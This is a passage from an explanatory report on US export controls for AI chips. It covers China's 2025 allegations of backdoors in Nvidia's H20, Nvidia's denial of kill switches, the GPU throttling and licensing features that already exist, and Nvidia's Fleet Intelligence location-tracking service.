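The Commerce Department has meanwhile tightened controls on remote access to AI chips, a problem that a location check can't solve. A chip in a Malaysian data centre could answer every ping correctly while a company in Beijing rented it over the internet. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, explains that Chinese companies could use advanced chips this way despite US restrictions on physical sales to China. One company under suspicion is Megaspeed International, a data-centre operator with an office in Singapore.

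BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access on 15 November and said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had drafted it. The rule took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, which an agency can put into force before it has finished considering public comments.

According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, companies need an export licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to certain customers. These customers are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule therefore depends on who the customer is as well as where the chip is.

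It also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion. Qualifying buyers with a US headquarters or parent company are exempt, but exporters must report the transactions. Supporters of the Chip Security Act hope that reliable checks would let the government relax restrictions like these.

The remote-access control would be harder to enforce by technical means than a check on a chip's location. A chip can't normally identify the company paying for a job, so the data-centre operator would have to check who its customers are and keep records. Workload checks might detect a large training run but wouldn't show who had ordered it. The control puts the legal duty on companies and doesn't rely on a mechanism in the chip. An operator that served a restricted customer without a licence could face penalties,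 but its chips would keep running.

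## What did China allege about Nvidia's chips, and on what evidence?

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors in its H20 chip. The CAC said that American lawmakers wanted tracking features in exported chips, and that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies as mature. It published no technical analysis of the H20, and as of December 2026 it does not appear to have published a finding.

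### A chip made for China

Nvidia developed the H20 for the Chinese market after the US tightened export restrictions in late 2023, according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. The H20 is a cut-down version of the H100. Wang Xinxi, a Chinese technology columnist cited by Asia Times, thought Huawei's Ascend 910B already had more computing power than the H20. He wrote that Chinese companies still used the H20 for its higher bandwidth and its support for CUDA, the Nvidia software platform that many AI developers rely on.

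In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked H20 sales by requiring an export licence, which Nvidia expected to cost it up to $5.5 billion in a single quarter (*China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips*, TRT World, 2025). Washington reversed the decision in July. China summoned Nvidia about two weeks later, when the company expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s there (Tang, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, 2025). According to Asia Times, Nvidia had just ordered 300,000 H20s from its manufacturer, TSMC, for about $3.6 billion, or $12,000 each.

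China's Ministry of State Security had already warned about foreign chips in a notice posted on 21 July. It said that some might contain backdoors planted during design or manufacturing, and suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems. The White House's AI Action Plan, which recommended exploring location verification, came out the same week.

### What the regulator said

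The CAC's statement is only a few sentences long, and Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates it in full. The CAC said "serious security issues" had come to light in Nvidia's chips but didn't describe them. It mentioned the American lawmakers and the experts without naming them. It cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, and required Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20s sold to China and to submit supporting material. Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors.

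The CAC did not clearly say that the H20 contained a remote-shutdown mechanism, although some English reports gave that impression. In the Reuters wording carried by TRT World, Nvidia's chips "have" mature tracking and shutdown technologies. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) describes the technologies "of Nvidia chips" as maturing, which could simply mean that somebody knows how to add them. Caixin's *Nvidia Summoned by Beijing Over Security Risks* (2025) went furthest, reporting that the CAC had asserted the technologies were built into the H20, but Geopolitechs' translation does not support such a definite claim.

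The phrase "vulnerabilities and backdoors" also covers more than "backdoor", the only term many headlines used. Vulnerabilities can be unintentional, and any chip as complicated as the H20 probably has some. Nvidia could therefore have been truthful about backdoors and still have had vulnerabilities to explain.

### What a summons means in Chinese law

A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. Geopolitechs identifies one article in each of the three laws that lets officials call in a company and tell it to fix a problem. For instance, Article 56 of the Cybersecurity Law lets officials who discover significant security risks in a network summon the head of the company that operates it. That article seems to fit Nvidia poorly, since Nvidia sells chips and its customers run the networks. The CAC also didn't say what it had discovered itself, as opposed to what it had heard from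 the United States.

The possible fines were small. A company that refuses to correct a security defect in its products faces a fine of at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), roughly the price of six H20 chips.

The greater threat to Nvidia was a cybersecurity review, a separate procedure that can shut a product out of much of the Chinese market. The CAC opened a review of the American memory-chip maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and announced on 21 May that Micron had failed. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and many other Chinese companies became wary of buying them. The CAC had not opened a review of Nvidia when it issued the summons, but Geopolitechs said one was likely if Nvidia's explanation was unconvincing and the US continued to pursue location verification.

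### Where the remote-shutdown claim came from

The most likely origin of the CAC's claim is an interview that Representative Bill Foster gave while planning his chip-tracking bill. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), published on 5 May, reports his view that the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's products. Independent technical experts told Reuters they agreed. Foster's view matches the first half of the CAC's claim quite closely.

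Reuters's reporting doesn't match the second half of the claim. Reuters reported that Foster's proposed boot lock would be technologically more complex than checking a chip's location, and that he was still asking chipmakers how they would do it. The experts agreed only about tracking.

Chinese state media later came close to confirming this origin. On 10 August the state-media account Yuyuan Tantian published *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025), which credited Foster with saying that the technology for both tracking and remote shutdown was mature. The article also cites a report on "on-chip governance" by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The CNAS report discusses licences that a manufacturer could stop renewing, and finds that leading companies, including Nvidia, already sell chips with many of the functions that on-chip governance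 would need.

These functions could help build an off-switch, but a chip can have them without having one. Petrie's firmware design would rely on the H100's secure boot, for example, but somebody would still have to write the licence check and install it.

| What the CAC said or implied | Likely source | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| US lawmakers want tracking in exported chips | Foster's plans and the Chip Security Act | Yes |
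| Tracking technology is mature | Foster and the experts who spoke to Reuters | Largely, although nobody had put it into broad use |
| Remote-shutdown technology is mature | Foster's boot-lock proposal and the CNAS report | No, only some of the ingredients exist |
| The H20 may contain a backdoor | None that the CAC identified | No |

### Does any of this show that the H20 has an off-switch?

Even if the experts had said that remote shutdown technology was mature, this would show only that Nvidia could build it. Foster's proposal is, if anything, weak evidence that Nvidia had not built it, because he wanted a law requiring chipmakers to add a lock and was asking them how it might work. A secret mechanism could still exist without his knowledge.

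The Chip Security Act can't have caused Nvidia to put anything in the H20's circuits, because Nvidia had designed the chip and was selling it in China before April 2025, and lawmakers introduced the bill only in May. The dates don't rule out later changes to firmware and drivers, which Nvidia can update after a sale.

Yuyuan Tantian's article explains how someone could build a backdoor into the H20 but offers no evidence that anyone did. It suggests a hidden circuit that cuts the chip's power after a set time or at a certain temperature or voltage, start-up firmware that won't run without authorisation, or an instruction hidden in a software update. The article also points out that Nvidia sells the H20 almost exclusively in China, so an attack on it would harm hardly anyone else. That makes the H20 an unusually convenient target but isn't evidence of a backdoor.

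The article's simplest example is a chip that shuts down after 500 hours of use. A chip in constant use would reach 500 hours in about three weeks, so Chinese companies that had bought H20s before the April ban would have noticed the shutdowns long before the summons. A longer timer, or a shutdown triggered by a rare combination of conditions, would be much harder to rule out.

### Has anyone published technical evidence?

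Nobody appears to have published a firmware analysis or chip teardown showing a backdoor or remote off-switch in the H20. Chinese experts were careful at first. In a China Daily report from the day after the summons, reprinted as CTILS's *Experts* (2025), Pan Helin, a member of a government advisory committee, discussed what would happen "if" Nvidia's chips had backdoors.

The H20 is hard to inspect, so the lack of evidence doesn't prove that it has no backdoor. Liu Xinran, a researcher at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, said that most of the design is secret and that outsiders can't read the source code of the key drivers and firmware, so nobody could check the chip properly in a short time. *警惕!芯片安装“后门”,招数不少* (马 and 武, 2025), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports his remarks and describes several ways to hide a backdoor. Zhou Hongyi, the founder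 of the Chinese security company 360, told the newspaper that drivers would be the easiest place to hide one, since they are complicated and Nvidia updates them from time to time.

Liu's point was a good reason for patience in August 2025 but is a weaker one 16 months later. Outsiders can sometimes uncover what a manufacturer hasn't documented. The same article describes how researchers at a Russian security company found a hidden setting in the firmware of Intel's Management Engine in 2017. The setting turns the Management Engine off, which would reduce what an intruder could do with it. That makes it a poor example of a backdoor, although the article presents it as a backdoor switch that the US National Security Agency may have requested.

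Outside China, commentators were mostly sceptical. The American security expert Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quoted the news without giving an opinion, but his readers discussed it at length. One cited Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, who was "skeptical" of a deliberate backdoor because the CAC had given so little detail. Another asked why the CAC had relied on AI experts rather than cybersecurity experts. It probably did so because the idea came from American AI policy, where researchers and lawmakers were discussing what chips ought to do.

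Schneier's readers also asked how an "off" signal could reach a GPU, which normally sits inside a server in a data centre that may block outside connections. This is a serious objection to a switch operated by remote command, but not to a timer, which needs no signal. A timer, however, can't respond to events. A dead man's switch would avoid both problems, but one reader, Clive Robinson, thought its regular "stay alive" messages would be obvious to anyone watching. An owner could test for such a switch by disconnecting some chips and seeing whether they stopped working, although a chip that needed a message only once a year would pass a test of several months.

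In *NVIDIA's H20 Chips and China*, the Indian analyst Nelika (2025) similarly considers a deliberate backdoor unlikely, because it would endanger sales and Nvidia had agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue from them. That agreement dates from August 2025, so it is weak evidence about older chips. Nvidia's commercial interests also don't rule out sabotage by someone else, and Zhou claimed that American intelligence had once planted code in a disk maker's products. Nelika is more worried about undiscovered flaws, which an attacker could exploit even if they were accidental.

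### What happened to sales

Chinese buyers came under pressure within days, although the CAC had found nothing against Nvidia. On 1 August, the *People's Daily*, the official newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee, published an online commentary calling for convincing assurances from Nvidia. Yuyuan Tantian's article of 10 August concluded that the H20 was unsafe, outdated and wasteful of energy. A week later, a commentary for Xinhua by Zeng (2025) linked the summons to American proposals for "hardware kill switches".

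Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), published on 12 August, reports that the authorities had also sent companies notices over several weeks discouraging use of the H20. The notices most strongly discouraged using it for government and national-security work, including work by private companies. On 22 August Reuters relayed a report that Nvidia had told its suppliers Samsung and Amkor to stop work on the chip. According to Nelika, this came after regulators had urged companies such as Tencent and ByteDance not to buy it.

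The dispute then moved to a stronger chip, the H200. In January 2026 the US began reviewing applications to export it to China case by case. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In July a US official described deliveries so far as very limited, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026).

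By late August, some H200 chips had reached ByteDance and Tencent under Chinese import licences. The US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China, according to a report that month (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*).

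Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200-generation products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, more than forecast. On 17 November Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said Nvidia was no longer shipping them but gave no reason. AsiaOne reports that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

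Procurement records show that a Chinese university with close ties to the armed forces bought H200s in October 2026, according to *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026). The purchase is surprising because the 2025 notices had warned most strongly against using the H20 for sensitive work, and a fear that Nvidia's chips could be switched off should apply to the H200 too. But a single purchase is weak evidence of national policy, and the university may have wanted the chips for work whose loss would do little harm.

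### Security, bargaining or support for Huawei?

China's security concern was probably genuine, at least in part. American lawmakers had openly discussed stopping chips from starting up, and Chinese engineers couldn't inspect the H20 well enough to rule out a hidden mechanism. The Ministry of State Security had issued its warning ten days before the summons. A government doesn't need proof of a backdoor to keep a product out of sensitive systems, and the US took a similar approach to Huawei's equipment in 2019. But the security concern explains the limits on government use better than it explains the pressure on private companies.

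Beijing may also have been bargaining. The summons came two days after American and Chinese officials finished trade talks in Stockholm. *For Nvidia* (Chen, 2025) also notes this timing. Asia Times describes the return of the H20 as part of an exchange in which China resumed shipments of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. China's commerce ministry denied asking for the chip. Casting doubt on the H20's safety would have made the American concession look less valuable, and it gave Nvidia a strong commercial reason to oppose the tracking bill. The only evidence that Beijing was bargaining is the timing, and the CAC may have been preparing the summons for weeks.

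Support for Chinese chipmakers explains more of what happened later. In July 2025, US cabinet members Scott Bessent and Howard Lutnick said publicly that the H20 was not an advanced chip and that selling it could slow Huawei's growth in China. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese scepticism about the H20 rose sharply afterwards. Yuyuan Tantian complained about the H20's speed and energy use, which have nothing to do with backdoors. AsiaOne attributes the later limits on the H200 to Beijing wanting to rely less on American technology. Keeping most H200s outside the mainland would do little to protect their Chinese users from a remote shutdown, but it would leave more of the domestic market to Huawei.

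These motives are hard to separate, because a country that makes its own chips doesn't have to worry that the United States could switch them off. Beijing could also want that independence without believing in a backdoor, because Washington had cut off the supply of new H20s in April 2025 with a licensing rule alone.

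## What did Nvidia deny, and does the denial hold?

On 5 August 2025, five days after the Chinese summons, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The statement combines a factual claim about products on sale, which a single counterexample would refute, with a view on policy, which could be wrong even if the factual claim is true.

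Nobody has published a counterexample to Nvidia's denial, although the company does sell software that slows a virtual GPU when its licence lapses. Reber's policy argument is convincing against an "off" signal sent over a network, but less so against other designs. His Nvidia post never mentions China. He complains about "pundits and policymakers" who want to require kill switches and warns of harm to American security, so he was probably addressing Washington at least as much as Beijing.

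### How the wording changed

The August post's description of kill switches arguably excludes any that the buyer has agreed to. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling* quotes a December 2025 statement from Nvidia that no feature within its GPUs allows "NVIDIA or a remote actor" to disable one. This statement makes no exception for consent, so even a disclosed off-switch would make it false. But it covers only features inside the GPU, which excludes licence servers and arguably drivers, and it does not rule out slowing a chip. In another post that month, Nvidia added "hardware tracking technology" to the list of things it says its GPUs do not have.

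All these statements describe Nvidia's chips at the time. Only the August post also covers the future, promising that trustworthy systems will never contain such things. That promise reflects Nvidia's intentions, and a new law could override it.

### The single point of failure

Reber's main argument is that a built-in way to disable chips would be "a gift to hackers", because anyone who gained control of it could use it. Good security relies on several layers of protection, so that no single failure can shut a system down. He cites Spectre and Meltdown, two families of processor flaws that became public in 2018 and that governments and companies hurried to fix. He suggests it would be strange to start adding weaknesses on purpose.

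The best reply is that Nvidia is already a single point of failure. Its data-centre GPUs run only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so someone who stole the signing key could sign firmware that blocks every job. Customers accept this risk because they need Nvidia's updates and trust the company to guard the key.

That trust has limits. In February 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and stole two certificates the company had used to sign Windows software. Other criminals soon used them to make malware look genuine. The certificates had expired, but Windows would still load some drivers signed with them. Lapsus$ is not known to have obtained the keys used to sign GPU firmware.

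The theft supports Reber's argument more than his critics', since it shows that even an experienced company can lose signing keys. A kill switch would add another valuable key, perhaps held by a government agency with less practice at protecting one. Stolen firmware keys are also harder to exploit than a stolen kill-switch key would be, because the attacker still has to get the fake firmware onto each machine, while an "off" signal might need only a network connection.

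The argument is much weaker against a licence, because a thief can't use a stolen licence-signing key to stop anyone's chips, but the certifier is still a single point of failure.

Reber also lists machines that contain Nvidia GPUs, including MRI scanners, air-traffic radar, self-driving cars and casino games. Most of the list is irrelevant because the proposals concern powerful data-centre chips, but a hospital could depend on those chips through a cloud service.

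### The Clipper Chip

Reber's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip for telephones that the Clinton administration announced in 1993. The National Security Agency (NSA) had designed it to give callers strong encryption while letting the police listen in when they had legal authority. It did this through key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of a secret key:

1. Each chip received its own 80-bit key at the factory. Two government agencies each held one part of it, and neither part was any use alone.
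2. At the start of a call, the two phones agreed on a temporary key for that call. Each chip then sent a short block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. This held the temporary key, encrypted with the chip's own key, along with the chip's identity number and a 16-bit checksum.
3. The receiving chip tested the checksum and refused to decrypt the call if it was wrong.
4. To listen in, the police read the identity number from the block, obtained both parts of that chip's key from the agencies and used them to recover the temporary key.

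Step 3 is a gate that fails closed. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way past it. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a block of random data passes the test about once in 65,536 attempts. A caller could try random blocks on their own equipment until one passed. Each attempt took Blaze about 38 milliseconds:

65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds, or about 42 minutes

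The receiving chip would accept the successful block, but the police would find no usable key in it, so the caller would have the NSA's encryption without the backdoor.

Reber describes the flaws as ones that could let malicious parties "tamper with the software". Blaze's attack on the Clipper Chip let users escape the government's control but didn't help outsiders listen to anyone's calls. The closest equivalent for an AI chip is a smuggler forging a licence, which a proper digital signature would prevent because nobody could guess one in a realistic amount of time. The Clipper Chip's best-known flaw is therefore a reason to design a gate carefully rather than avoid having one.

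The rest of the comparison supports Reber's argument better. The escrow agencies together held the means to decrypt calls on every Clipper phone, which made them an obvious target. Customers didn't want the product either, and the government largely gave up on it within a few years. Foreign buyers in particular had no reason to choose a phone whose calls American officials could decrypt, and they might feel the same about a chip those officials could shut down. The government had announced the escrow system publicly, but that wasn't enough to win the public's trust.

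Unlike key escrow, a licence doesn't require the certifier to hold any secret belonging to the chip, and withholding a licence doesn't expose the customer's data. Abuse of either system could deprive an operator of computing power, but abuse of escrow could also compromise their privacy.

### The parking brake and the phone

Reber compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake, in case the dealer decides the customer shouldn't be driving.

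American car lenders have long used something quite close to this. They have dealers fit "starter interrupt" devices to cars bought by people with poor credit, so that the car won't start if the borrower misses a payment. The *New York Times* reported in 2014 that about two million vehicles had them. Borrowers agreed because they might not have got a loan otherwise, and a foreign company might similarly accept a licensed chip if the alternative was no chip. But lenders have also misused the devices. Some borrowers told the newspaper that their cars had shut down when they were only days late, or when they needed to take a child to hospital.

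A chip certifier could be bound by published rules and answer to a court, unlike the dealer in Reber's comparison, who acts on a whim. These limits would reassure an American company more than a foreign one, which has no vote on the rules and may have little chance of winning in an American court.

He prefers optional software that the customer controls, such as a phone's remote wipe or tools for diagnosing faults and monitoring performance. This works well when the owner wants the protection, but a smuggler will not install a program that reports where the chips are.

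Reber most harshly criticizes "hardwiring" a kill switch into a chip, which he calls a permanent flaw. This is a fair criticism of locks that nobody can update, such as those in Petrie's 2025 design. It doesn't apply to the Chip Security Act, which would not require a hardware mechanism.

### Can existing Nvidia products stop or slow a GPU?

Nvidia documents several functions that can hold a GPU back. The table shows who controls each one.

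| Function | Who controls it | Effect on work | Can someone other than the operator use it remotely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware | Nvidia signs it; the owner normally decides when to install it | New firmware could stop or slow the chip | Not unless someone installs it |
| Ready state in confidential computing | The customer's administrator | The chip accepts no work until the administrator marks it ready | No, though the preceding check may depend on Nvidia |
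| Attestation | Nvidia supplies the reference values; the customer decides what to do with the result | None by itself | No |
| Virtual GPU licence | Whoever runs the licence server, either the customer or Nvidia | Slows an unlicensed virtual GPU | Yes, if Nvidia runs the server |
| Mining limiter | Nvidia, through its drivers and firmware | Roughly halved the speed of one kind of cryptocurrency mining | No, it acted automatically |
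| Power brake | The server's power system | Cuts clock speeds by half or more | Only someone who controls the server |

Signed firmware gives Nvidia the most power over its chips in the long run. From about 2014, many of its graphics cards would not leave their slow start-up speed without firmware that Nvidia had signed, so for years they ran far below normal speed with Nouveau, an open-source driver written by volunteers. But a signature requirement doesn't give Nvidia remote access to chips that are already running. To change those chips, Nvidia would have to release new firmware and wait for owners to install it, and large customers might test it first.

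Nvidia already sells a chip, the H100, with a gate that fails closed. The gate is part of confidential computing, a mode that encrypts a customer's data so that the cloud company hosting it can't read it. In this mode, the H100 starts up as "not ready", and its driver refuses to run any jobs until the customer's administrator enters a command that marks the chip as ready. The administrator normally checks the chip by attestation first. Nvidia doesn't take part in marking it as ready.

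Nvidia can still affect the check. According to documentation from Intel, which offers its own attestation service, even a verifier running on the customer's site gets its reference values and certificate status from Nvidia. If Nvidia's service went down or Nvidia revoked a chip's certificate, a customer who insisted on a fresh check might be unable to start work. The ready state isn't a kill switch, because the customer could skip the check or leave confidential mode. If a government removed both options, the ready state would be much closer to a kill switch.

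Nvidia's denial is hardest to reconcile with its virtual GPU licences. The software divides one physical GPU among several virtual machines, and each machine borrows a licence from a server for a limited time, typically a day. According to Nvidia's licensing guides, an unlicensed virtual GPU starts at full capability, but the software caps its graphics at 15 frames a second after 20 minutes and at three after 24 hours. Earlier guides also list the loss of CUDA, which most AI programs need to use the GPU. Full performance returns once the machine gets a licence.

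This is a dead man's switch with a grace period and a degraded mode, in a product that companies already use. A customer can run the licence server on site and control it themselves. If Nvidia hosts the server, it could in principle slow the customer's virtual GPUs by declining to renew their licences. That would count as a kill switch under a broad definition that included severe throttling.

The licensing example still doesn't contradict Nvidia's denial. Nvidia publishes the licence terms, so customers know about the limits. The software restricts only the virtual GPU, not the physical chip, so the owner could stop dividing the chip and use it directly. But the example weakens Reber's claim that single-point controls are "always a bad idea", because Nvidia uses a mild one to collect its fees.

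The mining limiter shows that Nvidia can also deliberately make a chip worse at one task. Nvidia introduced it in February 2021 to make graphics cards less attractive to people mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. The driver checked for signs of Ethereum mining and roughly halved the mining speed when it found them. Nvidia said that a secure exchange between the driver, the chip and its firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limit, but within weeks it accidentally released a test driver without it. When Lapsus$ broke into the company a year later, it demanded, among other things, that Nvidia remove the limiter. Nvidia dropped the limiter in October 2022.

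The limiter applied the same rule to every card of that type, so nobody could use it to stop a particular customer's card. Nvidia had also advertised it. But it shows that a company can build a restriction against its customers' wishes and struggle to keep it in place.

The power brake appears in Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale*, a list of the information its monitoring software gathers. An external signal, usually triggered by a power limit, cuts the GPU's clock speed by at least half. A hacker who took over the server's management system might be able to abuse this, but could also simply turn the server off.

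### Why outsiders can't prove Nvidia right

A researcher could refute the denial by finding one hidden off-switch and showing others how to trigger it, but to prove the denial, someone would have to examine every circuit, firmware version and driver and be sure they had understood them all.

Testing a chip from the outside can't rule out a hidden kill switch. If a chip shut down only on receiving one particular 128-bit code, a tester trying a billion codes a second would need about 10<sup>22</sup> years to try them all. In any test a customer could practically run, that chip would behave the same as one without the switch.

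Reading the source code helps, but Nvidia has published only part of it. In 2022 it began releasing the source code for the part of its Linux driver that runs in the operating system's kernel. Firmware on the GPU now does much of the driver's former work, and Nvidia releases that firmware only as compiled code. Researchers can slowly reverse-engineer it, as Dragon Sector did with the software on Newag trains. They would also need to inspect the circuits of more than one chip, because finding one harmless doesn't show that the rest are.

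Even a complete inspection would soon be out of date, because the next update could add an off-switch. Customers can limit this risk by delaying updates or blocking outside connections, but then they also miss fixes for flaws.

The fact that nobody has found an off-switch is only modest evidence for Nvidia's denial. Lapsus$ took a large amount of Nvidia's internal material in 2022, and nobody appears to have reported finding an off-switch in the part it published. But the theft happened before the H20 existed, and the group released only a fraction of what it claimed to have.

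### Fleet Intelligence

On 10 December 2025, months after Reber's post, Reuters (2025) reported that Nvidia had built location verification software for its chips. According to PC Gamer's summary, the software would use the chips' confidential-computing features and measure the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Tom's Hardware adds that the location estimate would be about as precise as ordinary internet geolocation, and that Nvidia had not formally confirmed that the software could locate a chip.

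Nvidia's own announcement hardly mentioned location. It described an optional service for finding overheating or faulty GPUs, with a dashboard that could group machines by site. The post stressed that the customer would install the software, and that the software "cannot modify GPU configurations or underlying operations".

The finished product, called Fleet Intelligence, went on general release in 2026 and is free. A small program on each server, called an agent, sends readings to Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia says these include the server's public internet address, its last start time and each GPU's serial number. The address gives a rough location, but an operator can easily disguise it by routing traffic through another country. The delay method is harder to fool because an operator can't speed up a reply.

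The agent can also use attestation to check that a GPU is genuine. Nvidia's attestation service returns a pass or a fail, daily or whenever the customer asks. According to Nvidia's technical introduction, this works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which the agent can still monitor in other ways.

Fleet Intelligence can't use attestation to confirm the identity of the chips at the centre of the dispute with China, because the H20, H100 and H200 are all Hopper chips. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code, so a dishonest operator could in principle alter it to report the serial numbers of chips that had gone elsewhere. Publishing the code also lets operators check what the agent sends.

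Nothing in the published design lets Fleet Intelligence disable a chip. The agent only reads data, and a failed integrity check produces a warning on a dashboard. Customers enrol each machine with a token that expires, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, but the token is for joining the service and doesn't control whether the GPU runs. An administrator can also stop the agent with one command, which Nvidia's documentation includes as a routine step before maintenance. The system fails open, so the chips would keep working without the agent, and somebody would have to notice that the reports had stopped and investigate.

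On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require non-US "neoclouds", cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs, to use Fleet Intelligence. The service had been largely optional until then, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. Nvidia's press release describes the service as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for audits by BIS, the US export-control agency. Nvidia thus publicly confirmed a function that it would not confirm a year earlier.

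Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs at the time of the announcement, a small part of the total. By comparison, about 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong that November, and Nvidia's own cloud service has run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs. The requirement applies to neoclouds, so it would not cover a smuggler posing as a university or a manufacturer, although Nvidia says it will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

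The press release specifies no penalty for a neocloud that refuses to run the agent. Nvidia's most obvious sanction is to stop selling to it, which would matter a lot to a company that needs new chips every year. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an Nvidia partner with business in Malaysia. He worried about delays from the new US export rules but would readily promise to use the tool if it helped his customers get approval. A company that had already bought all the chips it wanted would have less reason to cooperate.

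### What Nvidia told Bill Foster

On 12 November, two and a half weeks before that announcement, Representative Bill Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia had privately accepted that tracking was possible, according to Newsroom America's summary of the interview. He said that in technical discussions about the Chip Security Act, the company's representatives responded to its tracking measures with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

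Foster's account of the conversation is believable, although nobody else has confirmed it and, as a sponsor of the bill, he has an interest in showing that the bill would work. The CAIS Action Fund, which also supports the bill, quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification was "technically feasible to develop". Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s. Nvidia then chose to rely on location checks for its own compliance programme, which it is unlikely to have done if it thought they couldn't work.

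In March 2026, Nvidia's trade association called the requirements "untested, and potentially infeasible". "Potentially infeasible" is hard to reconcile with "of course", and Nvidia had introduced Fleet Intelligence three months earlier. Still, the remark doesn't show that Nvidia was dishonest, because an engineer may be confident of building a feature that nobody has yet tried on a million chips.

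Foster's account concerns only tracking. He doesn't claim that Nvidia's representatives said they could disable chips remotely, or that they had built a way to do it.

### Jensen Huang before Congress

House members questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, for nearly 12 hours on 1 December 2026. His most common answers were "I do not recall" and "I don't know", according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*. He had resigned in November after reports about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, one of the companies suspected of diverting chips to China, and returned 11 days later.

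Huang was more forthcoming two days later at a public hearing of the Senate Banking Committee, where he said that he did believe smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia's chips into China and that he regretted it. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, also quotes him as saying that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence to "help detect and prevent chip smuggling", but reports no remark from him about disabling chips.

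"Prevent" overstates what the tool can do, because it only reads data and can't stop a shipment or shut down a GPU. It could deter a company that fears discovery, and it could give Nvidia or BIS a reason to investigate.

Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after inspecting its data centres, where Huang said inspectors got the impression that the company "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". The sanction Huang described, ending sales, fits with Nvidia having no way to switch off chips it has already delivered. But it's weak evidence, because a company with a secret off-switch might not reveal it over one suspicious customer.

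The testimony also gives people less reason to rely on Nvidia's reputation for accuracy. Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged Huang over earlier statements that the company had found no evidence of diversion to China. He replied that he had not lied and had believed that Megaspeed wasn't diverting chips. Even if that is true, Nvidia's assurances about its customers turned out to be unreliable. The company knows far more about what it puts in its own chips, so an honest mistake about a kill switch is less likely.

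### Does compulsory tracking contradict the 2025 post?

Compulsory tracking doesn't contradict Nvidia's claim that its chips have no kill switches. Fleet Intelligence can't stop a GPU, and it isn't a backdoor, because the operator has to install it. It sends serial numbers and internet addresses to Nvidia, but it hardly counts as spyware, because the operator can read the source code and a list of what it collects. A customer who rents the GPU by the hour may know less about the data collection than the operator does.

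The December 2025 claim about "hardware tracking technology" is also literally true, because the chip doesn't report its position by itself and this system sends nothing without the agent. But on the newer chips, the agent's reports are trustworthy because each GPU signs its measurements with its own key, so the tracking's reliability depends partly on the hardware. A neocloud that must run the software to buy more chips may not care whether Nvidia classes the tracking as hardware or software.

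The main conflict is with the alternative Reber offered, which was optional software that users control and consent to install. Fleet Intelligence is no longer optional for non-US neoclouds. They can refuse it only by giving up Nvidia as a supplier, so their consent is limited. Bloomberg's reporters saw the whole compliance package as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*.

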